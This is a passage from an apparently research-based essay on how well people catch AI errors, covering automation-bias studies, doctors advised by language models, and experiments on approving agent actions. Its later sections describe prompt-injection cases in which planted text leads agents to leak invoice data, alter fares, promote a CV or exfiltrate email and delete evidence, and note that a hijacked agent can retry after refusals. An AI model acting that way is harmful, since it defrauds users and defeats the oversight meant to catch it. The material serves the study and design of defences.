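An aid's early performance affects how people treat it later. Nourani and colleagues (2022) varied whether people first met a system's strengths or its weaknesses. Those who saw the strengths first relied on the system more and made more errors, while those who saw the weaknesses first underestimated what it could do. Experts adjusted their trust over time, but novices showed more automation bias. An operator whose agent has paid suppliers correctly for a year has seen mostly its strengths, and may rely on it too much as a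 result.

#### Accountability

Mosier and colleagues tried to make their pilots check more carefully by telling them that they would answer for the result, but this had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable did double-check more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more conscientious to begin with. Kupfer and colleagues (2023) had a similar result in personnel selection, where emphasising responsibility did not make people verify an AI's recommendations more thoroughly, although warning them that the AI could be wrong did.

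Goddard and colleagues, however, list emphasizing accountability among the measures that reduce automation bias. A manager who stresses blame makes the clerk easier to coerce, and the pilots' results suggest that stressing blame may do little to reduce the bias.

#### Explanations

In many experiments, explanations of an AI's suggestions don't help people spot mistakes, even though they give people something to check. Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues (2023) showed radiologists heatmaps, coloured overlays that mark the parts of an image on which an AI based its suggestion. The heatmaps improved accuracy only when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, they encouraged over-diagnosis, probably because the radiologists concentrated on the coloured areas and neglected the rest.

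Other studies in Romeo and Conti's review point to different reasons for failure. Vered and colleagues found that explanations reinforced unwarranted trust in the AI, and Cecil and colleagues found that complex explanations added to mental load. But in a study by Jacobs and colleagues, very simple explanations made people most vulnerable to wrong advice.

People may need feedback to benefit from an AI's explanations. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed 74 papers on people working with AI. When participants received explanations and also learned the correct answers, the human–AI combination tended to outperform both the person and the AI working alone. When they received explanations without that feedback, the combination tended to do worse than the better of the two. Other differences between the studies could explain this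 pattern, but feedback is a plausible reason for the mixed results. If feedback does matter, explanations in approval prompts are less likely to help, because a clerk rarely learns whether an approval was right unless it went badly wrong.

### Doctors advised by language models

Older aids produced alarms, scores or labels, but a language model can write several persuasive paragraphs supporting a wrong diagnosis. Trials from 2025 and 2026 tested how doctors respond to such text.

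The most direct test is *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. All had completed a 20-hour course that included critical evaluation of AI output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Half the doctors received unaltered recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the patients.

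Doctors given sound ChatGPT advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained planted errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points across all six cases. If the errors lowered scores only on the cases where they occurred, the gap on those three was about 28 points. Reading the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70% of participants in both groups chose to read it. The trial had no group without ChatGPT, so it cannot show whether doctors with partly flawed advice did worse than they would have done alone. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a later trial with the same number of planted errors, doctors who also saw accuracy ratings scored 7.6 points higher than those who did not.

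How a model presents its advice also affects how accurate its users are. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to work alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4. Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 points more accurate than those who worked alone. Those who saw only a diagnosis, or a list of five possible diagnoses with short justifications, were not clearly more accurate.

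The step-by-step format did not make the radiologists better at catching errors, though. When GPT-4 was wrong, they followed it in about 30% of cases with step-by-step reasoning and in 25% to 31% with a bare diagnosis. With the list, they followed its wrong first choice in 63% to 80% of cases. The step-by-step answers were right more often than those in the other formats, and when Spitzer and colleagues compared only cases where the formats were equally right or equally wrong, the step-by-step advantage was no longer significant. Part of the gain therefore probably came from better advice. The list result is still a warning for designers, because a list seems to leave more room for judgment than a single recommendation, but here it made the radiologists more likely to follow wrong advice.

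An answer can be even more persuasive when it comes with evidence. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) asked 46 dermatology doctors to answer questions alone, then showed them a model's answer with its sources and let them change their own answers. Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The doctors corrected 110 wrong answers but abandoned 23 right ones.

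In 48 cases the doctor was right at first and the model was wrong. Doctors kept the right answer in 23 of the 25 cases where they thought no source supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of the 23 where at least one source seemed to support it. These numbers are small, and nobody assigned the sources at random, so the cases with apparent support may also have been more confusing. But the doctors had committed to the right answer before they saw the model's, which should have made them harder to mislead. A forged invoice attached to an approval prompt would have the same role as a source that seemed to support the model's wrong answer.

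### When the pair does better than either partner

People follow bad advice so often that it might be better to let the machine decide alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) compared people working with AI to people and AI working alone, using 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Differences in performance were measured with Hedges' g, the gap between two averages in standard deviations, corrected for small samples. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

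The result depended heavily on who was better to begin with. When the person was better than the AI, the pair beat both (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, adding the person made the result worse than the AI's own (g = −0.54). One of the experiments showed both patterns with the same interface and an equally accurate AI:

| Task | AI alone | Person alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
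| Classifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the machine. They did not test this directly, but it is consistent with Bainbridge's objection that a person who is worse than the machine has no clear basis for correcting it. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as an operator does.

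Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) have since updated their analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and read the studies. The October 2026 version covers 420 papers, and the results are much the same. People did better with AI than without it (g = 0.53), but the pair did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.35). The second figure is based on only 171 of the 1,955 comparisons, because few experiments tested the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues checked only 30 papers at each stage by hand.

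In the new data, explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, which the 2024 analysis had not found. These gains may have come from people following the AI more often, which raises scores when the AI is usually right, rather than from people catching more of its mistakes.

There are exceptions to the average. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), people working with GPT-4o did better than the model alone, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* reports on more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the judgements of people and AI models gave more accurate results than pooling those of either alone, because people and models made different errors. Shi and colleagues found something similar for safety judgements.

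An approval prompt shows the operator the machine's proposal before she has formed her own view. Agudo and colleagues (2024) found that people who saw an AI's suggestion before making their own judgement were significantly more likely to agree with it when it was wrong.

These averages also mostly treat all mistakes as equal, which limits their use in deciding whether to keep an approval gate. Suppose the clerk wrongly delays forty honest payments, each delay costs the firm €48, and she stops one fraudulent transfer of €48,000. The agent alone would have made one error instead of forty, but her review still leaves the firm about €46,000 better off.

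### Rejecting good advice

People also ignore correct answers from machines. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave half of 50 doctors access to GPT-4 in addition to their usual resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that doctors with the model had a median score of 76% and those without it 74%, which is not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it.

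Later trials found more benefit from pairing doctors with AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites one in which GPT-4 helped doctors choose treatments, though they took longer, and another in which AI improved their diagnoses whether it gave its opinion first or second. Doctors with the model did not clearly outperform the model alone in either trial.

The same person can both reject good advice and accept bad advice. In a study by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors were wrong and the model was right, they adopted its answer in 64.3% of cases and stayed wrong in the rest. When the doctors were right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer in 64.6% of cases. They could partly tell good advice from bad, and they made both errors at about the same rate.

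People's stated opinions of machines are a poor guide to which mistake they will make. Gaube and colleagues (2021) found that radiologists rated advice lower when they believed it came from an AI, but relied on it anyway. A manager who asks the clerk whether she trusts the agent may therefore learn little about how she handles its requests.

In an approval system, the harm from under-reliance depends on which machine the operator distrusts. If the clerk rejects a sound proposal from the agent, a supplier is paid late, whereas dismissing a correct warning from the filter that monitors the agent lets a harmful payment through. Telling her to be more sceptical of AI in general could make her better at judging the agent's proposals but worse at judging the filter's warnings.

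### From the laboratory to the approval prompt

The students in the cockpit study had a task much like an operator's. A machine recommended an action, the evidence against it was in view, and they had other things to do. They still followed most of the wrong instructions, which is good reason to expect commission errors from people who approve agents' actions. The results for time, experience and a good record probably carry over too, though the size of the effects will vary with the work.

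The measured rates are harder to apply outside the laboratory. Researchers plant errors often because they would otherwise need enormous samples. Errors affected 12% of events in the cockpit, 30% of the later mammograms, and half of the patients in the ChatGPT trial. In practice, errors can be much rarer. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 12 of those its error led pathologists into a harmful mistake. A lower error rate means less harm in total, but it also gives the operator a longer run of correct proposals before the first bad one. Nourani's results suggest that the operator would then be less prepared for it.

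In most of the experiments, the task also ended once the participant answered. An agent keeps working from whatever the operator approves, and *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* warns that a wrong judgement can then carry over into later actions and plans.

The largest difference is that in most of these studies nobody was trying to persuade the participant. The cockpit aid failed on a schedule unrelated to how busy the student was, and when a student ignored it, the next event came up. Even in the ChatGPT trial, where researchers wrote the errors deliberately, nobody invented an emergency or blamed a doctor for hesitating. Someone who wants a payment approved can send the request on a Friday afternoon, attach a convincing invoice and imitate a supplier whom the clerk knows. An agent can also reply to a refusal and try again. Operators under attack would probably catch fewer errors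 than participants did in these experiments.

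## Experiments in which people approve or supervise agent actions

In the laboratory studies, people mostly decided whether to follow a machine's advice. Newer experiments test the operator's actual job of allowing or refusing an agent's proposed action. Across three of them, the catch rate ranged from 14% to 76%. Much of the spread probably comes from differences in how rare the harmful proposals were and how much the approval prompt showed.

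### One dangerous command among dozens

The largest experiment comes from Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes how the company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers took part in a coding study in a purpose-built environment and answered the agent's permission prompts as they worked. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only the displayed text changed, so approving it did no damage.

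The testers refused the dangerous command in 143 cases, or 13.6%. With this many people, the sampling error is about two points either way. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, an automated filter that reviews the agent's actions in place of the user, and it blocked 937, or 89%.

The testers also refused a smaller share of dangerous commands as a session went on, falling from about 17% early to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the filter's rate stayed flat. Even when fresh, they did worse than the exhausted reviewer in Turan's simulation, who caught one dangerous action in five. Fatigue or habituation may not explain the whole drop, because the testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked fastest all along.

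### What the person added to the filter

Anthropic also published how often the two disagreed. The filter blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused 6 that the filter allowed. The other cells follow by subtraction:

| | Filter blocked | Filter allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

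A firm that used both human review and the filter, and stopped a command whenever either rejected it, would have stopped 943 of the 1,053 commands, or 89.6%. The filter alone stopped 89.0%, so more than a thousand human reviews would have caught six additional commands.

Part of the explanation is that the testers' errors were correlated with the filter's. The testers caught 14.6% of the commands that the filter blocked, but only 5.2% of those it missed (6 of 116). If the errors had been unrelated, the testers would have caught about 16 of the 116. Presumably some dangerous commands look more ordinary than others, which makes them harder for both people and models to detect.

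But the correlation is weak. These counts give a ρ of about 0.09 in the formula from Guo and colleagues. Even with fully independent errors, the pair would have reached only 90.5%, so the testers added little mainly because they caught little overall.

The same table suggests a risk for firms that send the commands a filter flags to a person instead of blocking them. The testers approved 800 of the 937 commands that the filter would have blocked. If they had held the final say on those and behaved the same way, the firm would have stopped 137 dangerous commands, or 13%. They would probably have done better, since they would have seen far fewer prompts and known that each one was suspect. The experiment didn't test this arrangement, although it is the common one.

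### How far to trust the 13.6%

The testers had nothing of their own at stake. A command that wipes a disk is much less alarming in somebody else's test environment than on a developer's own machine, so a tester might understand it and still approve it. Paid participants also have a reason to finish quickly. On the other hand, the testers knew they were being evaluated, which ought to have made them more careful. Nobody had disguised the command or invented a reason for it, as a real attacker would.

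The company also has an interest in the result, which it published in the announcement that made auto mode the default for most of its paying users. The vendor recorded the approvals, which helps, but the announcement doesn't list the dangerous commands or say how many different ones there were. If the testers saw only a handful of different commands, the filter's 116 misses could all come from one or two of them, and the overlap calculation would be weak evidence about other commands.

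The announcement also doesn't report how many harmless commands auto mode and people each refused in the same sessions. A filter that blocked every command would score 100% on this test, so without those figures readers can't judge whether auto mode tells dangerous commands from safe ones better than people do.

In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the programmer Willison (2026) accepts the main conclusion. He calls confirmation fatigue real and thinks automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. But he notes that the filter still missed 11% of the dangerous commands, and he wants more independent confirmation of the company's separate claims about prompt injection.

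The catch rate among developers in general may differ from 13.6%, but even a rate three times as high would leave most dangerous commands approved. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to production systems. That advice makes sense only if people review more carefully when they are rarely asked and the stakes are obvious. There is some reason to think they do, since Claude Code users reject whole plans far more often than single commands.

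### Everyday actions in plain language

People did much better in a smaller experiment with ordinary errands. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) recruited 113 Americans who work outside the software industry. Each supervised a simulated assistant through one day of 18 actions. Eleven of the actions, such as booking a ride to the airport, were necessary for the day's tasks. The other seven, such as reading recent bank transactions or posting publicly that the user was travelling, went beyond those tasks, though no outsider had attacked the agent.

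Participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6% of the overreach and let through 94.1% of the necessary actions. Several differences could explain why they did so much better than Anthropic's testers. They saw only 18 prompts, 7 of them for overreach, so refusing never became unusual. Each prompt described the action in plain language, with the amount or the recipient. The overreach was also milder, which makes the 59.6% harder to interpret. About 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm the flight, which some of them may well have wanted, while only 21% approved the public post.

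For a second group, a model reviewed the actions first. It allowed eight and escalated ten, including all seven that were overreach. This raised the share of overreach among the prompts from 39% to 70%, so by the refusal rule worked out earlier, these participants should have been much more willing to refuse. But they blocked 53.9%, slightly less than the group that saw every action. Eighteen prompts in a day are too few to wear anyone out, so a filter saves little attention. The participants also may not have realised that most of the prompts they saw were suspect.

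The third group set standing rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed most of the decisions. When prompted, they approved 66.8% of the overreach they saw, compared with 40.3% in the group that approved each action. Overall, the share of overreach they blocked was 20.1 percentage points lower than in that group (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1).

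It isn't clear why writing rules would make people more permissive. Perhaps the rules made them feel protected, though they didn't rate their control any higher than the other groups did. Yan also added some people to this group after random assignment had ended, which weakens the comparison. Still, it is easy to imagine the same pattern in an accounts department. A clerk may sensibly write the rule "ask me about new bank accounts", but she still has to decide whether to approve one on a Friday afternoon when the supplier's deadline is close.

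### What the prompt shows

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of harm that is visible only in an agent's earlier steps. A user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. Instructions planted in a vendor's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks for permission to send that file to the auditor. The tool, the recipient and the file name are all acceptable, so the user can't tell that anything is wrong without knowing what went into the file.

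They tested four approval screens on 80 unpaid volunteers, with 20 people per screen. Each person judged 12 proposals, half of them harmful. The first screen had a short description of the action. The second added the action's exact details, such as the file and the recipient. The third also had the user's original instructions and a chronological log of everything the agent had done. The fourth contained the same facts as the third, but placed the relevant earlier steps beside the request and described their combined effect in plain words. In the invoice example, it showed that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor, but left the user to judge whether that broke the instructions.

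| Screen | Harmful proposals approved | Harmless proposals approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| Exact details | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| Details, instructions and log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| Same facts, organised | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Approvals of harmful requests fell by more than half, but people also approved fewer harmless ones. The better screens may have helped people tell the two apart, or they may have just made people more suspicious of all requests.

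Signal detection theory can roughly separate these effects if one pools all the decisions on each screen. d′, which measures how well people distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, is about 1.26 on the first screen and about 1.77 on the last. The first group caught 45% of the harmful requests and the last group caught 76%. If the first group had only become suspicious enough to refuse 14% of harmless requests, as the last group did, it would have caught about 57% of the harmful ones. Better discrimination therefore accounts for more than half of the improvement, and extra suspicion for the rest.

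Most of the benefit came from supplying facts, and the gain from organising them is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 harmful requests with the organised screen and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjustment, the approval rate for harmful requests was 7.9 percentage points lower with the organised screen, with a 95% interval from 19.7 points lower to 3.8 points higher. The organised screen also saved about five seconds per decision. When the violation depended on a chain of several intermediate files, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

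The extra refusals would matter more in an office than in the experiment, because nearly all real requests are harmless. If an office received 10,000 payment requests, 20 of them harmful, and these rates carried over, moving from the first screen to the last would stop about six more harmful payments and wrongly delay about 580 more harmless ones. At the costs used earlier (€48,000 for a fraudulent payment and €48 for a delay), the firm would save roughly €296,000 and lose about €28,000, not counting the clerk's reading time.

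The rates would probably be different in real work, because harmful proposals were far more common in this experiment, as they were in the laboratory studies. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance, and they wrote correct statements for the organised screen. In practice a monitor would have to produce those statements, and in a separate test without participants it detected 89.2% of violations. The remaining violations would have reached the user with no sign of a problem.

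### When the agent has turned against its user

In the invoice example, the agent followed an outsider's instructions while its user still thought of it as a helper. In *Are You Sure?*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) studied how often people notice this. They gave 303 people realistic tasks to complete with an agent, such as choosing the best candidate from a set of CVs. Each person did three of the nine scenarios, all of which contained an attack. In the CV task, one CV carried invisible text that promoted its author. In a travel task, the agent followed a planted instruction to add $10 to a competitor's fare. In an email task, the agent collected personal data from the inbox, sent it to the attacker and deleted the evidence.

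The questionnaire for each task asked whether anything had seemed unusual or questionable. Among people who had seen only a general disclaimer at the start, 8.6% answered "yes" or "unsure", and 2.7% also described the attack correctly. The paper uses both numbers as headline results, which is confusing, but they are a loose and a strict measure for the same group. I find the strict measure more informative. Since every task contained an attack, the study can't show how many people would have answered "unsure" about an honest agent.

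Both figures record what participants said they had noticed, and most participants were not deciding whether to refuse a particular action, so neither figure is a catch rate. Some of the attacks also left them very little to notice. Someone comparing two fares can't see the extra $10 without looking up the competitor's price independently, just as the clerk has to phone the supplier.

#### Warnings

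Two other groups received stronger warnings. In the group that saw a reminder with each of the agent's answers, 20.0% noticed something unusual. The strongest warning was an alert that interrupted users at suspicious output and required them to acknowledge it. In that group, 25.0% noticed something unusual and 17.2% described the attack correctly.

The alerts worked best where checking was easy. In the cover-letter task, the attack made the agent spell "University" in German, which anyone could see by rereading the letter. The rate at which people noticed the attack rose from 6.3% with the disclaimer to 40% with the alert. In the travel task, it rose only from 7.9% to 15%.

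The size of these gains is uncertain. One part of the paper describes three groups of about 100 people each, but its tables list 183, 60 and 60. The overall rate it reports, 14.1%, fits only the group sizes in the tables, so the results for the stronger warnings probably come from 60 people each.

People who received the stronger warnings but still missed the attack often trusted agents more afterwards. They took the alerts as a sign of a careful system, and one said the alert "improved my overall sense of safety". If the clerk's firm adds warnings to some of her prompts, she may come to treat prompts without a warning as safe.

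#### Experts and failure modes

Technical professionals noticed slightly less often than other participants, at 6.8% against 9.6% with the disclaimer and 22.2% against 26.5% with the interactive alert. In a scenario where the agent recommended a malicious software package, none of the technical professionals noticed, compared with 8.1% of the others. Li and colleagues call this the "expert's paradox" and suggest that experts judge the quality of the agent's output but assume its integrity.

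The gaps are small, and only 21 professionals saw the alert, so the safer conclusion is that expertise gave no visible protection. Even that differs from the mammogram study, where the most experienced radiologists were best at resisting wrong suggestions. Perhaps the radiologists could apply their skill directly to the error, while a programmer's skill doesn't reveal what an attacker has hidden in the agent's reference documents.

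From the participants' comments, Li and colleagues derived six patterns of failure:

- In *task-focused tunnelling*, people concentrate on finishing the job and have no attention left for anything else. Only 24% of the disclaimer group even remembered seeing the disclaimer.
- *Partial verification* means checking the first few results and trusting the rest.
- *Utility override* means accepting a known risk because the agent is so useful.
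- *Transparency preference* is the habit of reading warnings as evidence of a good system.
- *Algorithmic adherence* is the assumption that an agent which performs well must also be secure.
- *Vigilance degradation* is essentially complacency.

These are interpretations of what people said afterwards, and the study did not test them individually. People who felt sure they could spot problems in AI output noticed a problem 8.0% of the time, about as often as less confident people (8.9%). People who placed little trust in the agent's output on a given task noticed a problem about three times as often as the rest (23% against 7%). But they reported that trust in the same questionnaire that asked what they had noticed, so noticing something odd may have lowered their trust rather than the reverse.

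### Watching the agent work

A user can watch the agent and step in without waiting for a prompt. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, using websites with "dark patterns", design tricks that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make. Each of 22 people did eight web tasks alone and watched recordings of OpenAI's browser agent doing eight others. The researchers counted letting a recording run as approval and skipping it as disagreement.

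Supervised runs avoided more tricks overall than people working alone, doing better on ten of the sixteen and worse on two. Everyone avoided the other four in both conditions. Two-thirds of the people working alone fell for a pre-ticked box that shared personal data, compared with a fifth of the supervised runs. False deadlines and messages meant to induce guilt fooled nobody in either condition. That is mildly encouraging, but these were shopping and social media sites with fictional personal details, so participants had less to lose than a clerk facing an angry supplier.

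The supervisors may deserve less credit than these results suggest. Tang and colleagues had earlier tested six agents without supervision and picked this one because it was the most careful. On its own, it had avoided eleven of the tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. The supervised runs did worst on those five, with avoidance rates between 25% and 82%. Most of the failures therefore came on the kind of decision that the agent would have handed to a person.

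People also avoided many tricks by abandoning a task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. The study counted this as success even when the person had not identified the trick. Every website contained a trick, so the results don't show how many tasks people would have abandoned on websites without tricks.

Supervising the agent led people to notice less. They reported noticing no manipulative design in 66% of supervised tasks, compared with 59% of tasks they did alone. Several looked only at the product the agent had selected, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Thirteen of the 22 said they had to guess why the agent made its choices, because the display showed its actions but not its reasons. Similarly, a clerk who follows the agent through one invoice may never open the earlier invoices, which show the old account number.

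#### Reviewing the record afterwards

Showing people more of the agent's reasoning also has problems. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of a web-browsing agent called Magentic-UI, each with 12 employees of a large technology company. In the first, participants used the agent for several tasks, including working out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task ended with a wrong answer. In six cases, the agent could not find the price of a child's ticket and estimated it instead, and only three participants noticed.

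The agent's full record was too long to read comfortably, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary on finished tasks. Participants recognised 39% of the wrong answers with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short text linked to the evidence, and 65% with a checklist of requirements and assumptions. The tasks differed for each kind of summary, so the ranking is only a rough guide.

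Participants who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process had looked reasonable. The process behind a fraudulent payment can easily look reasonable too, because the agent opens the email, reads the new account number and prepares the transfer in a sensible order.

In the last study, an improved checklist linked to the record competed with the agent's standard display:

| | Standard display | New display |
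|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when a person found an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when a person missed an error (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The gain in accuracy was from 35 to 37 correct judgements out of 48. The rise in false confidence was large (g = 0.85), but its 95% interval runs from 0.01 to 1.88, so the true effect could be close to zero.

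Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the green ticks in their checklist may have misled people. The display ticked a requirement whenever the agent had recorded it as met, even if the record was wrong. The organised screen in Hossain and colleagues' study showed facts about what the agent had done and left the reader to judge the result. People's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with that screen than with the plain log. The studies are small, so the contrast could be chance, but designers can easily apply the lesson by keeping the agent's opinion of its own work off the approval prompt.

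### Questions instead of approvals

In all of these experiments, people looked for faults in something the agent had already decided or done. An agent can also ask its user a question before it decides or acts. Half of the participants in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study said they wanted more such questions, and two of them wanted the agent to ask its questions all at once to avoid repeated interruptions.

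Asking questions can greatly improve an agent's work. For *SWE-Clar*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built 100 programming tasks from real freelance jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. Every task began with an incomplete request. The agent could ask the client unlimited questions, but then had to write the software without further help. A task counted as a success only if the software passed every test.

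| Model | No questions | With questions | Full requirements from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 5% | 39% | 71% |

The client, however, was another AI model that had the complete requirements and never lost patience, and a second model checked its replies before the agent saw them. Real clients are often busy or unsure what they want. By asking questions, the agent also learned technical details that the automatic tests needed, such as the program's exact input format. Without these details, a program could do roughly what the client wanted and still fail the tests, so the scores of 5% and 6% probably exaggerate how badly an agent does when it doesn't ask.

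*Asking What Matters* (2026) reports a similar result, also with a simulated user. A coding agent did better on its tasks when a separate module, trained for the purpose, questioned the user before the agent started work.

A question such as "Has this supplier told us about a new bank account?" directs the clerk to a particular fact, while an approval prompt such as "Approve urgent payment?" leaves her to work out which fact is missing. Most missing facts may also be available early. In the freelancers' real conversations with clients, an average of 69% of the requirements missing from the original request came out in the first quarter of the exchange.

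An agent that hasn't been hijacked can still misunderstand the answer. Across the nine models that Li, Wang and colleagues tested, agents misstated 3% to 6% of the initially hidden requirements that the client had fully explained to them. A hijacked agent has no reason to ask the question that would expose it, and could instead ask the clerk whether to send the payment before or after lunch.

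## Experiments on urgency, authority, threats and persuasion

Most of the approval experiments, like the laboratory studies, put no pressure on the participants. Researchers have studied authority, deadlines, persuasion and threats separately, but mostly with people in other roles, such as nurses on a ward, students reading email and members of the public chatting with a language model.

### Authority

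In 1966, the psychiatrist Charles Hofling and colleagues tested whether nurses would obey a dangerous order from a doctor they had never met. A caller calling himself Dr Smith phoned 22 nurses on their wards and told each one to give a patient a drug called Astroten (in fact harmless pills) at twice the maximum dose on its label. Hospital rules did not allow orders by phone. Spiegeloog, an Amsterdam psychology magazine, reports that 21 of the 22 would have given the drug if the experimenter had not intercepted them.

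Simply Psychology's *Hofling Hospital Experiment (1966)* adds that 11 of the 21 nurses who complied had noticed the excessive dose. The other ten had not, and assumed that a doctor's order must be safe. A clearer label might have helped those ten, but the other eleven complied despite knowing the dose was too high. Similarly, highlighting a new account number on an approval prompt may not stop a clerk who believes that the finance director wants the payment made.

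When the researchers described the situation to 33 other nurses, 31 said they would refuse. The nurses who had taken the call later explained that doctors often gave orders by telephone and became seriously annoyed if nurses did not obey. Everyday practice on the wards contradicted the rule. A firm that requires clerks to call the supplier before changing a supplier's account details will have the same problem if its directors regularly tell them to skip the call.

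Rank and Jacobson repeated the study in 1977 with a drug the nurses knew, and let them talk to colleagues. Only 2 of 18 nurses were prepared to give the overdose. Both results could be right because the conditions differed, though Simply Psychology takes the second as a sign that the original finding is unreliable. JoVE, a publisher of scientific teaching videos, attributes the lower compliance to the chance to discuss the order. Knowing the drug probably helped too, because a nurse who can name the harm can give the doctor a reason for refusing. JoVE also cites a 1995 study by Krackow and Blass, in which nurses who defied orders felt more personally responsible than those who complied. That is only a correlation, and telling pilots they were accountable did not make them check more carefully.

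#### Milgram and his successors

Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the early 1960s suggest that authority weakens with distance. An experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were fake. About two-thirds continued to the maximum when the experimenter was in the room, but only about one in five did when he gave his orders by telephone. The experimenter was a high school teacher playing a part, and Elms (2016), who worked on the study, recalls rehearsing him.

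Hofling's caller also gave orders only by telephone, yet nearly every nurse complied. The difference is probably that telephone orders were normal on those wards but strange in a laboratory. If so, a fraudulent request is most dangerous when it comes in the usual form of real instructions, which in an office with an AI agent is the approval prompt.

In a partial repeat of Milgram's experiment published in 2009, Jerry Burger stopped each session at 150 volts, just after the other person had first demanded to be let out. At that point, 70% of participants were ready to go on, compared with 82.5% in Milgram's version. Critics have long argued that some of Milgram's volunteers suspected the shocks were fake, and according to Spiegeloog, the repeats and the criticism together do not settle how far people would go. Later repeats suggest, according to JoVE, that people who know about such pressures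 do not necessarily resist them better, which is discouraging for firms that rely on awareness training.

Milgram's experimenter answered each hesitation with a scripted instruction to continue, and ended the session if the volunteer still refused after the fourth instruction. An AI agent can ask for approval again after every refusal unless its harness sets a limit.

### Deadlines and scarcity

In phishing tests, which are closer to office work, researchers send fake scam emails with different cues and count who clicks. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026) summarises several such studies, including a field experiment on 2,624 students and a workplace study by Williams, Hinds and Joinson. *Cognitive Triaging of Phishing Attacks* (2019) looked at real phishing emails that people had reported. *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025) compared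 how often people fell for emails with and without each cue.

| Who received the emails | Effect of urgency or scarcity | Effect of authority |
|---|---|---|
| American students | More responses | Fewer responses |
| Employees (Williams and colleagues) | More clicks | More clicks, with a stronger effect |
| Targets of real phishing | More clicks | No clear effect |
| People in Pakistan | 69.5% fell for urgent emails, 52.9% for others | More people fell for them |

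Urgency or scarcity was associated with more victims every time, while the results for authority conflict. Perhaps employees, who have bosses, are more impressed by a stranger's title than students are. The evidence for urgency is weaker than the table suggests. Williams and colleagues coded the cues in existing test emails, and researchers did not assign the cues in real phishing emails, so the urgent emails may have differed in other ways. The Pakistani study reports a test that compares the spread of two groups instead of their averages, so its 17-point gap is more informative than its tiny p-value.

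False deadlines don't always work. They fooled nobody in Tang and colleagues' web tasks, and they can make a message look suspicious. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) collected people's comments on phishing emails written by a language model. Among comments that judged urgency either way, 52.4% were favourable and 47.6% unfavourable. One reader said that a 48-hour limit "got me thinking", while another asked "why the pressure?" A third would normally look for a shared document in Microsoft Teams instead of clicking the link, a separate-channel check that works whatever the reader thinks of the deadline.

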